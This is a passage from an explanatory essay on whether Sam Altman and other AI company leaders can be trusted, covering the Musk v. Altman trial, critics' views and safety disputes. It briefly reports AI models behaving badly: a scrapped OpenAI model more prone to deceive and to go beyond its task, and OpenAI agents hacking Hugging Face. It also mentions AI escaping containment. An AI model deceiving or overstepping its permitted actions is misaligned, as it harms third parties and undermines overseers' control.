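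These findings help Altman, but less than OpenAI has implied. An executive can mislead a board without doing anything that obliges it to fire him. The summary cleared the company's finances and its statements to customers and business partners. It included no finding on whether Altman had told the directors the truth, the issue over which they had dismissed him. A board that acted in good faith presumably believed what it said about his lack of candour.

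OpenAI never published WilmerHale's report, so outsiders cannot see which of Sutskever's and Murati's allegations the lawyers tested or what they concluded about them. When the deposition became public in 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the review had "fully examined" the claims and had "unanimously concluded Sam and Greg are the right leaders". Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony* reproduces that statement from The Verge. In the 2024 announcement, however, Taylor stated the unanimous conclusion on behalf of the board. Choosing a leader is a business judgement, and directors could reasonably choose Altman even if they thought he had sometimes misled people.

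Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis they were there to end. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence but was "too removed" to judge the investigation. Publishing the report, with names redacted where necessary, would do more for Altman's credibility than citing it.

### Altman's answers

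Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May 2026 by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Molo then said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Altman rejected the other witnesses' description of him, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to the CNN report, he said of the old board that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He said he hadn't been aware of some of the specific accusations, and he called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

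Altman is denying intent here, but the board had accused him of not being consistently candid, and a chief executive can leave directors badly informed through carelessness or haste. Toner's account of the dismissal doesn't depend on a single deliberate lie either. She testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern covered his resistance to oversight as well as his honesty. So Altman may be telling the truth about his intentions, and the directors may still have been right that they couldn't rely on what he told them.

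No witness had more at stake than Altman, because Musk wanted the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership. The money mattered less, since Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, though he confirmed in court that he had an indirect one through Y Combinator.

Altman had been more self-critical a month earlier. In April 2026, days after The New Yorker's investigation appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, and he responded with a blog post. He wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which he said had badly hurt him and the company, or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" and apologised to people he had hurt. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the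 post at length. He also called the article "incendiary" in the post, but later said this was a "bad word choice" made after a "tough day", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

Altman does not admit to lying in the post, which he wrote as the trial approached. But conflict-aversion could plausibly explain much of what his colleagues described. Someone who hates disagreement may tell two rivals what each wants to hear, as Altman allegedly did with Sutskever and Pachocki, or leave an ultimatum unanswered, as he did with Amodei's. Conflict-aversion explains Murati's example less well. Telling her that the lawyers had approved something might have spared him an argument, but it was still a lie if he knew it was untrue.

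This explanation makes Altman look weaker and less calculating, which matters in judging his character. But it does much less to reassure a director or safety researcher who has to act on what he says.

### What the court decided

Musk, who had given OpenAI roughly $38 million in its early years, claimed in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He testified that he had known about early talk of a for-profit company, but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

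The evidence on that point was mixed. In 2017 Altman wrote to Musk, "I remain enthusiastic about the non profit structure!" But Sutskever, whose testimony otherwise hurt Altman, said there was never a promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Sutskever's willingness to help Altman on this question is another reason to take his criticism of Altman seriously.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

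The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

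So the court did not decide whether Altman had been dishonest. Even a verdict on the merits would not have resolved the 2023 dispute, because the jury was considering what Altman had promised a donor, while that dispute was about what he had told his directors and executives.

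## Is the problem Altman, or anyone in his position?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks Altman himself can't be trusted. Other well-known AI scientists outside OpenAI mostly see a bigger problem than Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames the race to build AGI, and Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton helped develop the methods behind today's AI, blames the companies competing in it. If Russell and Bengio are right, replacing Altman would do little good on its own. Even Marcus's best argument would also apply to Altman's successor.

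### Should one person decide what to release?

Marcus argued in a 2024 Guardian essay that Altman should not be trusted. In April 2026, after The New Yorker published its investigation, he wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the magazine had made the case "significantly more strongly". Marcus now relies largely on other people's evidence of Altman's dishonesty, so he adds little to the testimony of those who worked with Altman.

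Marcus added that Altman "often tries to change the narrative with hype" when he is in trouble. Marcus suspected that OpenAI's new report on superintelligence was meant to distract people from the company's finances, and he doubted that it was about anything "real or imminent". So a person can distrust Altman, as Marcus does, without sharing Hinton's fear that machines will soon be smarter than people.

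Marcus ended by asking whether, if a future OpenAI model could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, anyone would want Altman "deciding, unilaterally, whether or not it is ok to release the model". Marcus would not, and he wants people outside the company to review such decisions.

"Unilaterally" is a little too strong, because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But the committee is part of OpenAI and presumably relies on what the company's staff tell it about a model.

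Even if Altman were perfectly honest, it would still be unclear whether he could be trusted with AGI. An honest chief executive would have to judge from incomplete tests whether a model was dangerous, and would lose customers by delaying its release. The people harmed by a mistake would have had no say in the decision. Honesty would let outsiders believe what he told them about the tests, which matters a good deal, but it wouldn't make his judgement sound or give anyone else a veto.

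Something close to Marcus's case arose in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit", but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all".

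Jackson's reasons were mostly about incentives. After the news, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to make the announcement just before its annual developer conference. A company that loses business by being careful may not be careful next time. OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model while it worked on the failings, and outsiders have to take its word that it will do so safely.

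The decision is evidence against the charge that Altman puts profit first, because OpenAI gave something up by making it. It is also hard to dismiss as hype because, as Jackson pointed out, investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But even a good decision by OpenAI doesn't answer Marcus's question about why OpenAI should be the one to decide.

### Russell and the race

Musk's lawyers called Russell on 4 May 2026 as their only expert witness on AI technology. They paid him $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The fee is a reason for some caution, but his views predate it. He had long argued for tighter oversight of AI companies, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI.

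Russell told the court that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage", and that its lead would keep growing. He thought this winner-take-all contest was itself a threat to humanity. If companies or countries believe the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive lead, each will also see slowing down as dangerous.

eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) compares this with a December 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which modelled the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. RAND found that the incentives kept favouring acceleration until the competitors had some way to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks.

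In a pure prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference who runs the companies. But whether they face one depends on how much each side values winning and fears a catastrophe, and chief executives can differ on both. One who feared a catastrophe enough might slow down if he believed his rivals' promises to do the same. A reputation for dishonesty would do real harm here, because an agreement to slow down would achieve little if the other companies expected one party to cheat. So Russell's argument shifts much of the blame from Altman to the race, but it also gives a reason to care whether Altman keeps his word.

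Russell did not draw that connection in court. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that he could not discuss catastrophe or human extinction, because the case was about a charitable trust and not AI safety (Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*). When Molo, Musk's lawyer, objected that extinction was "a real risk", she called it ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

That left Russell with a list of other dangers, including cyberattacks, misaligned AI, discrimination, lost jobs and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", but he did not assess OpenAI's safety policies or examine its corporate documents in detail, so his testimony is no evidence about Altman's character. The tension he described also counts against Musk, whose own company was pursuing AGI.

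### Bengio, Hinton and the companies

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside these companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio also argued that the companies' leaders did not act on their own warnings. Altman and Dario Amodei had both spoken at the UN Security Council that autumn, and Bengio found their speeches very similar to his own. Altman had said, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio said that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, often spoke about the risk but had not done enough about it. He wrote that their actions were not those of "leaders who truly believe they have a choice".

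*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* makes the same complaint about the whole industry: companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and say they are locked in a race.

Bengio acknowledged in his letter that chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors. American companies say they must reach self-improving AI before China, and each says it must also beat the others because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio rejected both arguments and said the evidence showed that no company was prepared to build AI safely. He did not single Altman out or accuse him of lying.

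An obvious objection to Bengio's advice is that if the people who care most about safety leave, people who care less will make the decisions. Bengio conceded part of this, writing that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it lacked "people like you".

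Some researchers had already left by then, and two of them are useful witnesses because they had worked at one of OpenAI's rivals. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." If Altman were the whole problem, someone who had moved from his company to Amodei's should have noticed a bigger improvement.

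Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that "this is not about one particular company". In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Benton acknowledged that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but thought that was "partly a matter of luck". That seems fair, though it doesn't rule out that Anthropic is also more careful.

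Hinton has criticized profit-driven AI companies in general as well as Altman personally. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* printed his December 2024 Nobel banquet speech in full. In it, he named no company but warned that if companies motivated by short-term profits create beings more intelligent than people, "our safety will not be the top priority". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he later told Fortune that, for the companies' owners, short-term profits drive the research. His remark about used cars was also aimed at three company heads, not just Altman.

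The underlying problem is a conflict of duties. A company's leaders have a duty to its shareholders, who want a return, but AGI could also affect everyone else, who mostly want to be safe. Anthropic faces the same conflict, although Hinton thinks it worries more about safety than its rivals do. It sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

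OpenAI's directors are legally required to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, which reduces this conflict. But a legal duty doesn't remove the commercial pressure, because a company that falls behind will struggle to raise money or keep its staff.

Hinton and Bengio have backed a remedy that doesn't depend on who runs any company. In October 2026 they joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record when containment fails (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

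### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside oversight of this kind depends on employees telling outsiders what is going on, so the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers caused alarm. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni over a "breach of trust". An investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

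The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

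OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. The two accounts may be compatible, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator. Whether firing him was reasonable would depend on what he disclosed and how clear the rule was.

Without those facts, the episode is a dispute about how OpenAI treats its safety staff and doesn't settle whether Altman can be trusted. Neither side has publicly attributed the decision to him. The dispute still matters to how far outsiders can trust the company. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

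### Distrust of Anthropic

Anthropic, Altman's main rival, faced a similar attack a month later. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

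The organisers also cited a change Anthropic made in February to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more powerful models. The company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). That resembles the complaint about OpenAI and the Superalignment team, since in both cases a company abandoned a public safety promise.

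Marcus signed, so his distrust extends beyond Altman. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories shared an alarm at any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic could fit this description without anyone there lying, because sincere people can talk themselves into such a belief. Bengio admitted that he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

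The number of signatures is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic is, because the signatories wanted very different things. Some were researchers who want to halt the race. Others were accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and may have objected mainly to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation. The signatories complained that Anthropic alone presented itself as a safety company while "Anthropic and its rivals" were all racing, but they did not say it was worse than OpenAI. The statement does show that people would still distrust the head of a leading AI company if Altman resigned and Amodei took the lead.

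### Altman's answer and the reply to it

Altman agrees with his critics that nobody should have this much power. "No one person should be trusted here," he said in 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*). In an April 2026 blog post, he compared AGI to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels, which people can't stop trying to control once they have seen it, and wrote that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". The Decoder reported that he wanted to share the technology widely and keep the democratic system in control, with OpenAI as a stakeholder that did not have "all the power".

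In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. He added that fear of AI escaping control could lead to this, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a dig at Amodei, who wants stronger government regulation.

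Altman is right that a government or international body strong enough to stop a dangerous model would also hold a great deal of power and might misuse it. But his argument is also convenient for him, because weaker regulation would leave more decisions to companies like his.

OpenAI's record on sharing the technology is mixed. In 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, whereas Anthropic had released none by August 2026. OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed. There may be good safety reasons for that, since a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, but keeping the models closed leaves control of them with OpenAI, where Altman says it should not be.

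The strongest case for Altman seems to be that the alternatives are no better. Brockman, Altman's co-defendant, testified that Musk had sought sole control of OpenAI and "said people needed to know he was in charge", SecurityWeek reported. Musk's side made the same accusation against Altman. Jackson saw "huge incentives" for rivals Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI to ignore safety concerns and catch up while OpenAI held back its model.

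This is a decent reply to anyone who thinks a different chief executive would solve the problem, but it doesn't address Marcus's demand for outside review, which would also apply to the alternatives. Bengio blames the race on similar reasoning, in which every company thinks the others would be worse.

Critics also answer that Altman's principles do not bind him. The safeguard he offered in 2023, the board's power to fire him, failed within days of its first use. Marcus said at the time that investors' efforts to bring Altman back made him feel "sick to his stomach". Three years later Jackson made much the same objection, saying that without a legal framework the public must rely on "the good intentions of companies that have every reason to behave recklessly". Altman may sincerely want no single person or company to control AGI, but under OpenAI's rules he still makes the final decision on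 releasing a model unless the safety committee steps in.
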